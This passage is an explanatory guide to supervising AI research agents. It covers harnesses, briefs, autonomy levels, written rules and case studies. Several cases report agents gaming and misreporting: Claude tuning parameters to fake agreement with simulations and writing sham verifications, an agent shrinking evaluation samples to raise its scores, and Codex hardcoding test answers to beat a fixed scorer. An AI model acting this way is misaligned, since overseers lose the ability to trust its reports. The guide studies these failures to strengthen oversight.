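# Managing AI agents that do research: how to divide, delegate, check and redirect their work

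## What a research agent is and what managing one involves

A research agent is a language model with access to tools (a code interpreter, files, web search, computing hardware) that carries out many steps of a research task without a prompt for each one. Such agents now run experiments, derive results and write papers over hours or days. A person, the overseer, still has to set their tasks, judge their results, decide when to step in and take responsibility for the work.

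*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a research agent as a system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, such as reviewing literature or running experiments. A system that a human prompts at every step, like a chatbot, does not qualify, however capable its model.

### The loop, the context window and the harness

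A language model on its own only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, reads that text and carries out the actions the model requests. For example, if the model writes a request to run a training script, the harness runs the script, appends the printed output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then reads the output and writes its next request. The model's plan is also text, which it usually writes early on and revises as results arrive.

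*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the phases of one such loop. After loading the instructions and tools, the harness assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, determines whether the reply is a tool request or a final answer, collects the tool's result, and checks whether the conversation has grown too long. Then it starts again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. The model therefore decides when the work is finished, so its report that the work is complete needs checking like any other output.

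Besides passing messages back and forth, the harness can check an action before running it. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, lists such checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file lies inside the project. Some harnesses also include a verifier, which according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) tests whether the system accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's report. The harness also controls what the model receives at each call. Raschka argues that much of what looks like a better model is really better handling of this material.

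The reason is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one call. During a run (one stretch of work, from the agent's instructions to its report), the window has to hold the instructions, every file the agent opens, every command's output and the agent's own earlier messages. A few long training logs can take up much of it. Quality also declines before the window is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that a model recalls information in its context less accurately as the number of tokens (the word fragments it reads) grows, and calls this "context rot". This happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

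When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation and the harness opens a new window containing the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Compaction always loses something, and *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for the agent, warns that this may include detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In research, one of those could be an instruction not to touch the test data.

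This is why agents that work for hours keep notes on disk. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026), a practical guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, describes an agent that keeps a running report and a to-do list. It rereads both, along with the code's version history, at the start of every session and after every reset. Before recording was compulsory, the agent would run an experiment, keep the result only in its context window and lose it at the next compaction.

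Notes are also the first thing an overseer reads, but they contain only what the agent put in them. To find out what happened in hour three, an overseer has to read the trace, which is the full record of what the agent wrote, ran and received. Claude Code, for instance, saves each message, tool use and result to a file, and that file remains after compaction even when the model can no longer see its contents.

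Harnesses go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers built resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became useless. Advice on managing agents can presumably go out of date in the same way.

### Decomposing, delegating, checking and redirecting

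To see what the overseer does, suppose a team has trained a spam classifier on 200,000 messages labeled by people, some incorrectly, and tests it on another 20,000. Someone proposes a filter that discards messages whose labels look wrong, and the team wants to know whether it improves the classifier.

**Decomposition** means dividing a research question into parts that the overseer can assign and check separately. It differs from listing the steps, which agents do quite well without help. A list such as "load the data, apply the filter, train, evaluate" gives the overseer nothing to check until the end. The spam question divides better into three smaller questions. Do the messages that the filter discards really have wrong labels? Does a classifier score higher when it learns from the filtered data? If it does, would discarding the same number of messages at random have worked as well? Each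 answer could be wrong independently of the others. The overseer keeps the first question, since reading 200 discarded messages takes an hour and requires a human opinion about what counts as spam, and gives the second to an agent. The third can wait until the agent finds a gain.

**Delegation** is handing over part of the work with some discretion, meaning choices about method that the overseer leaves to the agent. Automation hands over no choices. A script that retrains the classifier every night does the same thing each time, and when it fails, its author can find the fault by reading it. An agent with the same goal may reach a result by a method nobody foresaw. Anthropic advises users to treat the agent like a capable colleague, giving it context and direction but letting it work out which files to read and which commands to run. That seems right for coding and debugging, but it is riskier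 for the choices that make a comparison fair. Those belong in the brief, the written instructions that set out the run's question, limits, resources and criteria for success. Here the brief specifies five training runs with the filter and five without, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) and all with the same settings. It also requires a gain larger than the variation between seeds.

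The agent comes back some hours later. Accuracy has risen from 91.0% to 93.1%, far more than the seeds vary.

**Checking** can stop at the output or go on to the procedure. To check the output, the overseer recomputes the accuracy from the saved predictions and gets 93.1%, as reported. To check the procedure, the overseer opens the trace and finds that the agent applied the filter to the whole collection before separating the training messages from the test messages. The filter therefore also removed 1,000 of the 20,000 test messages, and the classifier had been getting about 450 of those wrong. On the full test set, the same classifier scores 91.2%. The report contained no false statements or arithmetic errors, but the second classifier had been tested on an easier set of messages than the first.

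The brief never said that the filter must not touch the test data, because the overseer thought this was obvious. Zimmer and colleagues found that agents reliably violate expectations like this unless someone states them as rules. They watched a real agent cut the number of evaluation samples to save time, which also happened to make its own method look better. A reader who looks only at the results will miss such errors, because the errors make the results look better.

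**Redirection** means changing an agent's course, or stopping it, during or between runs. In this case, the corrected gain is only 0.2 points, while runs that differ only in their seed vary by about 0.3. Only 60 of the 200 discarded messages had wrong labels; the rest were odd but correct. The overseer drops the comparison with random discarding because there is no gain left to explain, and asks the agent to test whether a more cautious filter, which discards only the clearest errors, does any better. This time the overseer specifies in the brief that the test messages must be set aside first.

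The overseer interrupted the agent here because they had learned something that changed how useful the next run would be. Micromanaging also involves interrupting the agent, but for different reasons, such as telling it which plotting library to use or asking to approve each training run. That would have taken back decisions the brief had left to the agent, and the overseer would have had to keep watching the work.

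Experienced users do seem to distinguish the two. The survey page *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust* summarizes a 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions with Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that they had stopped vetting every step and were watching for signs of trouble instead. However, the study mostly covers ordinary use of a coding agent, and the pattern alone doesn't show that experienced users got better results.

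### Levels of autonomy

The overseer's share of this work depends on how much the agent does between human decisions. Zimmer and colleagues distinguish five levels, which the spam example can illustrate.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | In the spam example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | Everything | The researcher writes the filter and runs every comparison |
| 1. Consultant | Answers specific questions in a chat | Asks, and evaluates the answers | A chatbot explains common ways to detect wrong labels |
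| 2. Typist | Writes code or text without running it | Thinks, reviews and decides | An editor plugin drafts the filter's code |
| 3. Collaborator | Carries out one task, running and fixing its own code | Reviews each output and assigns the next task | The agent builds the filter, then waits for instructions |
| 4. Research associate | Works through a research plan, one experiment after another | Steers and audits | The agent runs the whole comparison overnight and reports |

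A researcher may use several levels in one project, and a higher level is not necessarily better. Zimmer and colleagues recommend the fourth, research associate, mainly where there are many possibilities to search through. The step from collaborator to research associate changes the human's job most. A collaborator stops after each task, so a bad idea wastes only one task, whereas a research associate goes on to the next experiment without waiting. Zimmer and colleagues concede that a research associate may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. They therefore include periodic review and correction in their definition of the fourth level, and they still expect the researcher to verify the results rigorously at the end and establish whether they are new.

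### What the agents can do, and what the evidence is worth

Agents in late 2026 can finish long tasks, but how long depends heavily on the kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a "time horizon", the time people need to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Results from daily work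 are also more modest than the benchmark results. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, twice the share in March (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*). They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally. An overseer who plans a week-long handover based on the benchmark is therefore taking a considerable risk.

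Most of what is known about managing research agents comes from people who have done it. The documented cases range from one physicist working with one agent to laboratories running many at once, and few include a controlled comparison, in which the same agents attempt the same task under two styles of management. An overseer's account of catching an agent in a particular error is good evidence that agents make that error, since the overseer had little reason to invent it, but errors that nobody caught are missing from these accounts. The evidence is much weaker when an overseer credits a success to a particular way of writing briefs, because the model, the task or the overseer's skill could each explain the success instead.

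Outsiders often cannot fill the gap themselves. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. In the spam example, a reader could have confirmed the 93.1% from the code and the final figure, but would have found the error only by knowing to check the order in which the agent filtered and split the data.

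## A physicist supervises one agent through a calculation

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor and author of a well-known textbook on quantum field theory, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as it did a calculation in particle physics and wrote a paper about it. Schwartz described the project in *Vibe physics*, an essay that Anthropic published in March 2026. The paper came out well, but the essay is most useful for its long and specific list of what went wrong.

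### The problem and the rules

In Schwartz's department, first-year theory students mostly take courses. Second-year students get a project with a clear method and endpoint, often a follow-up to earlier work. More advanced students choose their own direction. Schwartz gave Claude a second-year problem that he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. He reasoned that if an agent could not manage that, it could not manage the open-ended projects that advanced students take on.

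The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. It is 0 if the particles leave in two opposite jets and 1 if they leave evenly in all directions. It cannot exceed 3/4 when there are only three jets, so the simplest approximation predicts that the number of collisions drops suddenly to zero there, and the next one predicts an infinite spike just above. Schwartz wanted a prediction that stays smooth across this point (the "Sudakov shoulder"), which requires adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation.

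The physicist first asked each of the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, which specified a derivation, a comparison with earlier results, numerical checks against a simulation, and a final plot with uncertainty bands. All of them failed badly. The prompt described the finished paper quite well, but it didn't provide for a person to look at the work before the end.

So Schwartz coached one agent instead, under strict rules. He could give Claude Code only text prompts, and he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 if he had obtained those through text prompts too. He wanted to know whether some set of prompts, like the instructions one gives a talented student, could produce a good physics paper. The rules also make the case easier to learn from, because he had to put every correction into words.

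### A plan of 102 tasks

Schwartz asked Claude, GPT and Gemini each for a plan, had the models merge the best parts, and then had Claude break the merged outline into detailed sections. The final plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Task 1.1, for example, was to review a paper Schwartz had co-written about the same kind of shoulder in two related quantities, thrust and heavy jet mass.

Claude wrote the result of each task to a separate file and summarized each stage in another. It read its previous summary before starting a task and revised the plan as it learned more. Schwartz found these notes enormously helpful. He also told Claude to postpone the numerical work, which he expected to need close supervision.

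The seven stages took about two and a half hours. The rest of the two weeks went into running the simulations, writing the draft and, above all, dealing with errors. An appendix to *Vibe physics* lists 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens and some 40 hours of processor time for simulations. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours on oversight. That is about one message for every four seconds of his time, so most of the messages presumably passed between the model and its tools.

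### What went wrong, and what each correction consisted of

After finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude said it was ready for the second. Schwartz pointed out the gap, and Claude agreed at once. In the second stage, it crashed in the middle of a task and lost its context, and it also tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz then shortened the steps by having Claude do one task, write the summary and let him look before continuing. These errors were easy to catch because he only had to compare the plan with the files.

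**Missing and altered results.** By the end of the third day Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft, but it kept leaving out results. Before each new section Schwartz told it to go through its task files one by one and check that everything was in the paper, an instruction that required no knowledge of physics. These checks often turned up formulas in the draft that differed from Claude's own notes.

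By December 22 the draft looked professional, and its theoretical curves agreed with the simulation. When Schwartz read it carefully, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the curves match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude answered that it had been "just masking the problem" and would now debug it.

Schwartz writes that Claude faked results and hoped he wouldn't notice. He is guessing about the hope, and Claude's confession is weak evidence because he also found that Claude, under pressure, tends to give whatever answer he seems to want. But the adjusted parameters are enough to show that Claude faked results. Adjusting them was especially damaging because agreement with the simulation was one of the project's main tests, and that test could not fail once Claude had tuned the curves to agree.

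Schwartz corrected this by making Claude find the cause of each mismatch. Claude tends to stop looking once it has found one error, so he repeated the request until it found nothing new. After a couple of days it reported no more errors, but the two worst came later.

The uncertainty band around a theoretical curve shows how far the prediction moves when you vary the energy scales that the approximation depends on. Schwartz had asked for the standard treatment, which varies the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude decided the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then decided the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted that too. The plot looked excellent, but at this point Schwartz realized he would have to check every step himself.

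The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), restores the hard scale and varies it from half to twice its central value, in combination with three other settings. The grid has 495 combinations, and the band covers all the valid ones, which gives an uncertainty of 15–20% near the shoulder. The curve also keeps a small jump at 3/4, which Schwartz notes in the paper. He remarks that the correct plot looks similar to the altered one, so looking at the plot was not an adequate check, and someone had to go through how Claude had made it.

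Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas reduced to the known approximations. Claude produced documents titled as verifications, but they verified nothing. They contained coefficients that appear nowhere in the paper, along with plausible reasons why those coefficients had to be right. Schwartz then added a rule to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, telling it never to skip a step with phrases like "this becomes" or "for consistency", and to either show the calculation or say "I don't know". He also asked for line-by-line checks. He says the rule helped a little, but not enough.

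**Assertions and shortcuts.** The draft stated without derivation that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. Schwartz told Claude to start that calculation from scratch, and Claude found that the effect is quadratic in the momentum pointing out of the plane of the three jets. In the code, Claude replaced a formula from the paper with a simpler product it had seen in other examples, and the error took hours to debug. The simpler version had passed a test, but only because one factor equals 1 in the case tested, which automatically makes the product match the expected answer.

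### The wrong formula at the center

The most serious error was in the factorization formula near the beginning of the draft, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. A factorization formula splits the prediction into parts that a physicist can calculate separately: a hard function for the collision that creates the three jets, a jet function for the spread of particles within each jet, and a soft function for the low-energy radiation. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. Schwartz didn't spot the error right away, because the formula looked natural.

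The published paper suggests what that was. The paper Claude had reviewed in task 1.1 dealt with thrust and heavy jet mass, for which the jet function measures the total mass of a jet. Near the C-parameter's shoulder, total mass is the wrong thing to measure, because a jet that splits within the plane of the three jets doesn't raise the C-parameter. A jet of mass *m* contributes 12 sin²φ · *m*²/*Q*², where φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the jets, and *Q* is the total energy. No published jet function included this angle.

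The repair takes only a short calculation once one knows it is needed. To first order, the new jet function is the old one with the mass rescaled by 12 sin²φ and the result averaged over all angles. The average of ln(12 sin²φ) is ln 12 − 2 ln 2 = ln 3, so the new function differs from the old one by terms in ln 3. The soft function also contains terms in ln 3, and the two sets cancel in the final prediction, leaving a coefficient of about 7.8 (assuming five kinds of quark). This agrees with a result the physicists Catani and Webber published in 1997. With the old jet function, the paper's formulas leave the soft terms uncancelled and give about −4.6.

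The ln 3 term that Claude had masked earlier may have come from this same problem, though Schwartz doesn't say so. If it did, Claude hid the best clue to the central error by adjusting that term.

Schwartz told Claude "Your collinear sector is wrong" (the collinear sector is the part that describes the jets) and asked it to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude then fixed the formula and recalculated what depended on it. Schwartz had needed hours to verify that this was the problem. His prompt contains no mathematics, but to write it he had to know that the error was in the description of the jets and that fixing it required a function nobody had calculated before. Asking Claude to look for mistakes had not worked, because it assumed the formula was correct and checked everything else against it.

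*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar project that supports this reading. Nguyen supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it built software that predicts how galaxies cluster. Of the 15 problems he logged, he reports that the agent solved ten without his help. But it spent 33 of the sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics, and even an explicit prompt to reconsider one of its basic choices did not help. It redesigned the program only when Nguyen told it that a certain ripple in the distribution of galaxies blurs by different amounts in different directions. In both projects, the agent did not find the key idea alone but worked quickly once a physicist had named it.

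Schwartz also had to say which tests to run. One standard test checks that the prediction does not depend on the arbitrary energy scale at which one joins the hard, jet and soft functions. Another checks that the full formula reduces to the known approximations. Each test exposed bugs. Claude understood what he meant even when he was brief and rude, and ran each test in about five minutes. He thinks a student new to them might have taken two weeks.

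### What the other models caught

For the final round, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, and had GPT and Gemini check the calculations before he checked them himself. The models caught errors in each other's work. GPT also solved the hardest integral, for the soft function, after Claude's attempts went wrong. Claude then added the solution to the paper.

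Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign but still went through the calculations himself. In a few places all three had missed terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing the infinities that appear in such calculations, and none could explain a leftover log(4π). Models trained on much the same literature can evidently make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent checkers would be.

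Schwartz missed at least one error too. The January 7 version of the paper gives the product of two jets' direction vectors as 3 in the main text and as 3/2 in an appendix. The appendix is right (the product is 1 − cos 120°), and the detailed calculation there uses the correct value, so the error seems harmless. But it is an error of a factor of 2, and Claude had been struggling with simple factors of 2 since its first simulations.

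### The comparison with a student, and the tenfold speed-up

Schwartz concludes that Claude worked at the level of a second-year graduate student. He would have had to check everything in a student's first project too, but he says a student would never have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

This difference probably matters most to an overseer. A student progresses slowly, so the supervisor checks the work over months, whereas Claude produced a polished draft before anyone had checked the work behind it.

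Schwartz also thinks models lack "taste", the sense of which research directions might lead somewhere. In this project he supplied it himself by choosing the problem before the first prompt. He wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's policy forbids this on the grounds that a model cannot take responsibility. In the paper, he instead credits Claude with performing all the calculations and takes full responsibility for the content.

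Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone without AI. With Claude it took two weeks, which he calls a tenfold acceleration of his research. His figures imply a speedup of roughly 6 to 11 times over working alone and 26 to 52 times over working with a student, though part of a student's time goes into learning, which the project with Claude did not need to include.

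This is one person's estimate, and nobody did the same calculation without Claude for comparison. Schwartz had also picked a problem that suited the method. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", given that his essay appeared on Anthropic's website and urges readers to buy a subscription. Natelson adds that the tools work best in well-explored areas, and that a colleague found them much less effective on problems few people had studied. Schwartz himself reports that most of the ambitious problems he has tried since have failed. The paper itself does seem to be sound. Duraisamy reports in *The final few feet* that physicist colleagues he asked confirmed it was a real contribution. He thinks that Claude got most of the way to the result, and that no scaffolding could yet replace the hours of expert checking at the end.

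Opus 4.5 is also a year old now, so both the speed-up and the error rate may be different with a current model. But *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (October 2026) describes the same kind of error in another particle-physics calculation with Claude, which the physicists split into steps and checked one at a time. The paper reports that each check revealed problems, all of them from wrong assumptions that Claude made when its instructions were not strict enough. Unlike Schwartz, the team also had a collaborator do the same calculation without Claude, and they compared the results.

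### A similar account from Rutgers

David Shih, a particle physicist at Rutgers University, worked with Claude Code in much the same way on two papers in early 2026, using Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He communicated with it only by text chat. Claude wrote and ran the code, made the plots and helped draft the papers.

The first paper is about simplifying long equations. An expression in particle physics can have hundreds of terms and still equal something very short, but the short form is hard to find. According to Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, Shih, who had solved Rubik's Cubes with his children for years, realized that the same logic applied to these expressions. Because it is easy to make a simple expression complicated, one can scramble it at random, record the moves that undo the scrambling, and train a small neural network to predict the next move.

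This gave Shih a large set of problems with known answers, which Schwartz didn't have. In *Learning to Unscramble*, Shih (2026) tested the network on expressions from earlier papers by other physicists. On one type, it fully simplified 4,731 out of 4,737, or 99.9%, against 92% for the best earlier method. He had first excluded expressions that overlapped with the training data or were faulty, and exclusions can make a result look better than it is, as in the spam example. They cannot explain the gain here, because the original set had about 5,000 expressions, so the network would have solved about 95% even if it had failed on every excluded one.

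Supervision was still necessary even with known answers to check against. In his June talk, *Adventures with Agentic AI (in particle physics)*, Shih (2026) recalls that Claude was "insanely fast but made tons of mistakes and kept forgetting things", and says that neither project would have succeeded without constant close supervision and detailed cross-checking. He estimates that the work took about two months, compared with 6 to 12 months for a student. In August he gave the same figures, but the comparison was with working "with a collaborator", which shows how rough such baselines are. His speed-up of three to six times is smaller than the one Schwartz claims, but he describes the projects as risky ventures into subfields that were new to him. The test sets may have made up for some of the expertise that Schwartz had to supply himself.

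Shih also helped test agents working without a physicist. Faroughy, Palacios Schweitzer, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, gave six agents ten tasks that required reproducing published analyses from the Large Hadron Collider. The published descriptions leave out details, so an agent has to fill the gaps with sensible choices. Most agents completed the tasks, but none reliably matched a physicist working with an agent. The agents did notably better when given a well-defined part of an analysis instead of the whole.

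## Written rules for agents that run overnight

Schwartz and Shih corrected their agents during the work. When an agent trains models overnight, nobody is there to correct it, so the overseer has to write the corrections down in advance. Zimmer and colleagues, who also proposed the five levels of autonomy, published a framework for this in March 2026. It consists mostly of text, with a file of instructions that turns an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code into a research associate. A container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) keeps the agent from damaging anything outside the project.

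### From a question to an approved plan

The researcher first gives the agent the research question, hypotheses and criteria for judging an answer. The agent also needs software, data and computing hardware, plus whatever the researcher already knows, such as derivations and approaches that failed. Zimmer and colleagues found it especially useful to provide working code and a written account of the problem.

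The agent then asks questions about scope, constraints and metrics. After reading the answers and the files, it adds project-specific instructions to the file of general rules. It also drafts a plan and sets up the running report and to-do list. It starts working alone only after the researcher approves the plan. A misunderstanding caught at this stage takes a few minutes to fix but could otherwise waste a night of computing.

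### The experiment loop and the notebook

Each experiment, or attempt at a proof, follows a loop of eight steps: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyze, record, commit and iterate. At the record step, the agent adds an entry to the report. The entry must include the goal, the hypothesis (why the approach should work), the method in mathematical notation, the files and lines the agent changed, a table of results, an analysis of why the approach worked or didn't, and the next steps.

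Required fields in a report may also affect whether an agent considers its rules. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a scoring model that didn't always apply the rules in its prompt. It became more likely to consider them when its output had to include a field naming the rules, though this is an observation from a single project.

However, the agent records its hypothesis after it has seen the result, so it could write one that fits. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a project on transmission power in mobile networks, avoids this problem by having the agent state one hypothesis before each run, along with the observation that would disprove it.

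Git, the version-control program that most programmers already use, serves as the laboratory notebook. It stores a series of snapshots of a project's files, called commits, each with a short message. The agent makes one commit per experiment, with the experiment's number, description and score in the message. In the morning the researcher can list all the experiments with one command and open the exact code behind any score. Git can also keep several working copies of a project, so several agents can work at once without overwriting each other's files.

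### Ten rules and the failures behind them

Zimmer and colleagues arrived at ten general rules, which they call commandments, largely by watching what their agents did wrong.

| Group | Rule | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 1. Never break a promise | The agent announced a full evaluation, then skipped steps or moved on to something else |
| Integrity | 2. Never manipulate evaluation | It changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which improved its own scores |
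| Integrity | 3. Never fabricate citations | Language models are known to invent plausible references |
| Autonomy | 4. Complete all autonomous work before reporting | It kept stopping to ask whether to continue, and dropped ideas that it thought would take too long to program |
| Autonomy | 5. Make it work before moving on | It ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", when the cause was one unnecessary matrix |
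| Rigor | 6. One variable per experiment | It combined a successful change with a new idea in the next experiment |
| Rigor | 7. Evaluate in tiers: a quick test for crashes, then a small subset, then the full evaluation | Agents may run an expensive evaluation after every small edit, or drop an idea because it failed on a toy problem |
| Rigor | 8. Bound your expectations | It reported a small gain as a success without working out how large a gain was possible |
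| Documentation | 9. Record everything | It kept results only in its context window and lost them |
| Documentation | 10. Verify before claiming | It derived a formula with an error, such as a missing factor of two, and the results still looked plausible |

They say a good rule should be explicit, falsifiable, and based on a failure that somebody saw. The expectation about the test data in the spam example was not explicit, because it was never stated. A rule is falsifiable if a person or the agent can tell whether the agent obeyed it. "Change exactly one variable per experiment" is falsifiable, but "be rigorous" is not.

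Not all ten rules pass these tests. Rule 1 includes the advice "Under-promise, over-deliver", which nobody could check, and the guide gives no specific incident for rules 3 and 7. Still, the tests seem sensible. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a chat agent that had both checkable and uncheckable instructions. The agent kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies in one study, but it praised or affirmed the user in about half of its turns despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable.

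Tying each rule to a failure also shows an overseer what the rule is for, so they can delete it when a newer model no longer makes that error. In the mobile-network project, the researchers wrote such a rule after their agent opened 17 families of model designs in an earlier campaign, ran one experiment on each and tuned none of them. They limited it to six families and protected each new one from rejection for a fixed number of experiments.

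Several of the framework's case studies illustrate what the rules are for. In a project on quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits), one method at first gave a perplexity of 437. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent looked for a bug, as rule 5 requires, and after the fix the perplexity was 9.22. In a project on optimization software, the agent derived an inequality the wrong way round, and the checks under rule 10 caught the error before the agent had built anything on it.

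A third project, on pruning (setting some of a model's weights to zero), illustrates rule 8. The researchers had asked the agent to repair their own method. The agent showed that the method was mathematically flawed. While working out why, it noticed that pruning weakened some rows of a weight matrix far more than others, and it proposed a ten-line correction. It also computed the best result any correction of this type could achieve. The ten-line version got 92% of the way to that result, so there was little reason to spend another night on a more elaborate one.

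### The optimizer study

The longest case study concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW, the usual choice, stores two extra numbers for every weight, while the newer Muon stores only one. Muon keeps a running average of recent updates as a matrix and reshapes it before applying it, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Zimmer and colleagues asked the agent whether Muon could be improved by using the memory it saves. They provided benchmark code that trains a small language model of 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, and several graphics processors to run experiments in parallel.

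The agent ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention and documented over 40 experiments. It found that Muon works better if the matrix is rescaled first. Muon reshapes the matrix in a fixed number of approximate steps, which come closer to the target when the matrix starts out well balanced. Rescaling alone lowered perplexity by about 3%. Separately, the agent tried weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which lowered perplexity by about 2%. With both changes, perplexity was about 5% lower than with unmodified Muon and 8% lower than with AdamW.

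A test of all four combinations (neither change, each alone, both) confirmed that the gains nearly add up, as expected if they are independent, since 0.97 × 0.98 is about 0.95.

The gain from weight decay is less interesting than the other, because weight decay is well known and the benchmark's version of Muon just didn't include it. If the agent had made both changes at once, it could have reported a new method that was 5% better, when about two-fifths of that gain came from adding a standard technique the baseline lacked. But Rule 6 also has a weakness. An agent that changes one thing at a time will miss two changes that help only in combination. The four-way test doesn't solve this, because it came after each change had already proved useful alone.

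The agent also found a variant that needs no extra memory and still gains about 4.8%. So, on the original question, the spare memory is hardly worth using.

This is a good result for one night, but it is preliminary because the experiments covered only one architecture and one dataset. In the quantization project, the agent studied the order in which a method processes the columns of a weight matrix. A better order reduced perplexity by 20% on one small Qwen model, which on its own would have looked like a solid general finding, but the reduction was 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B.

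It is also unclear whether the optimizer result is new. The agent found three recent papers that describe different ways to normalize Muon's updates and compared its method with two of them, but Zimmer and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that its combination is original. The agent chose its best configuration using the same validation perplexity that the study reports, which tends to make the chosen configuration look better than it is, although the gain persisted with other random seeds.

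The case studies show that an agent with these rules can work through a long series of experiments in an orderly way. But none of them includes a run without the rules, and a current model might do much of this unprompted. Some evidence also suggests that a fixed workflow can make agents do worse.

### One editable file and one score

In the same month Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which needs far fewer rules. The person edits only program.md, a file of plain-text instructions, while the agent edits only the training code for a small language model. A third file, which stays fixed, contains the data preparation and evaluation. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if the model then predicts unseen text better. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found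 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. For an overseer, the difference between autoresearch and the Zuse framework matters more. Autoresearch has a fixed time limit and a single score, so comparisons are fair almost automatically and there is little to plan or interpret. But it only suits questions that a computer can answer with one number in a few minutes. The pruning project would have been a poor fit, because its most useful outcome was something nobody had asked for.

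A fixed evaluation doesn't prevent gaming either. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used this kind of loop to build software that recognizes which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Their instructions allowed one idea per experiment and made the scoring code read-only. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did three runs each. Codex got an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, but it did so largely by writing the correct verse numbers for particular test recordings into its program, which didn't require changing the scoring code. Each Codex run contained between 19 and 41 of these verse numbers, and Claude Code's runs contained none.

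In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test (recordings the agent never saw), told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization and Codex's large lead both disappeared, though the general part of Codex's program did somewhat better than Claude's on the held-out recordings. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they can't say which change stopped the memorization.

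The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard, advises more caution about leaving agents alone. It recommends that researchers review the work between stages, for example after the hypothesis and after the code. It also suggests that agents today are often best used for a single stage. Loops should have a budget and a stopping criterion. Every number should link to the record that supports it, and the researcher should read the code behind a result to check whether it does what the text claims.

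This conflicts with rule 4, which is meant to stop the agent from pausing. Both can work if the agent pauses only between runs, after finishing everything in an approved plan. The right length for a run then depends on how much harm an undetected error would do, and the Kempner Institute advises reserving the most autonomy for well-defined, low-stakes tasks. This advice comes from practitioners, and the institute's page offers no experiments to support it.

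### Whether agents obey

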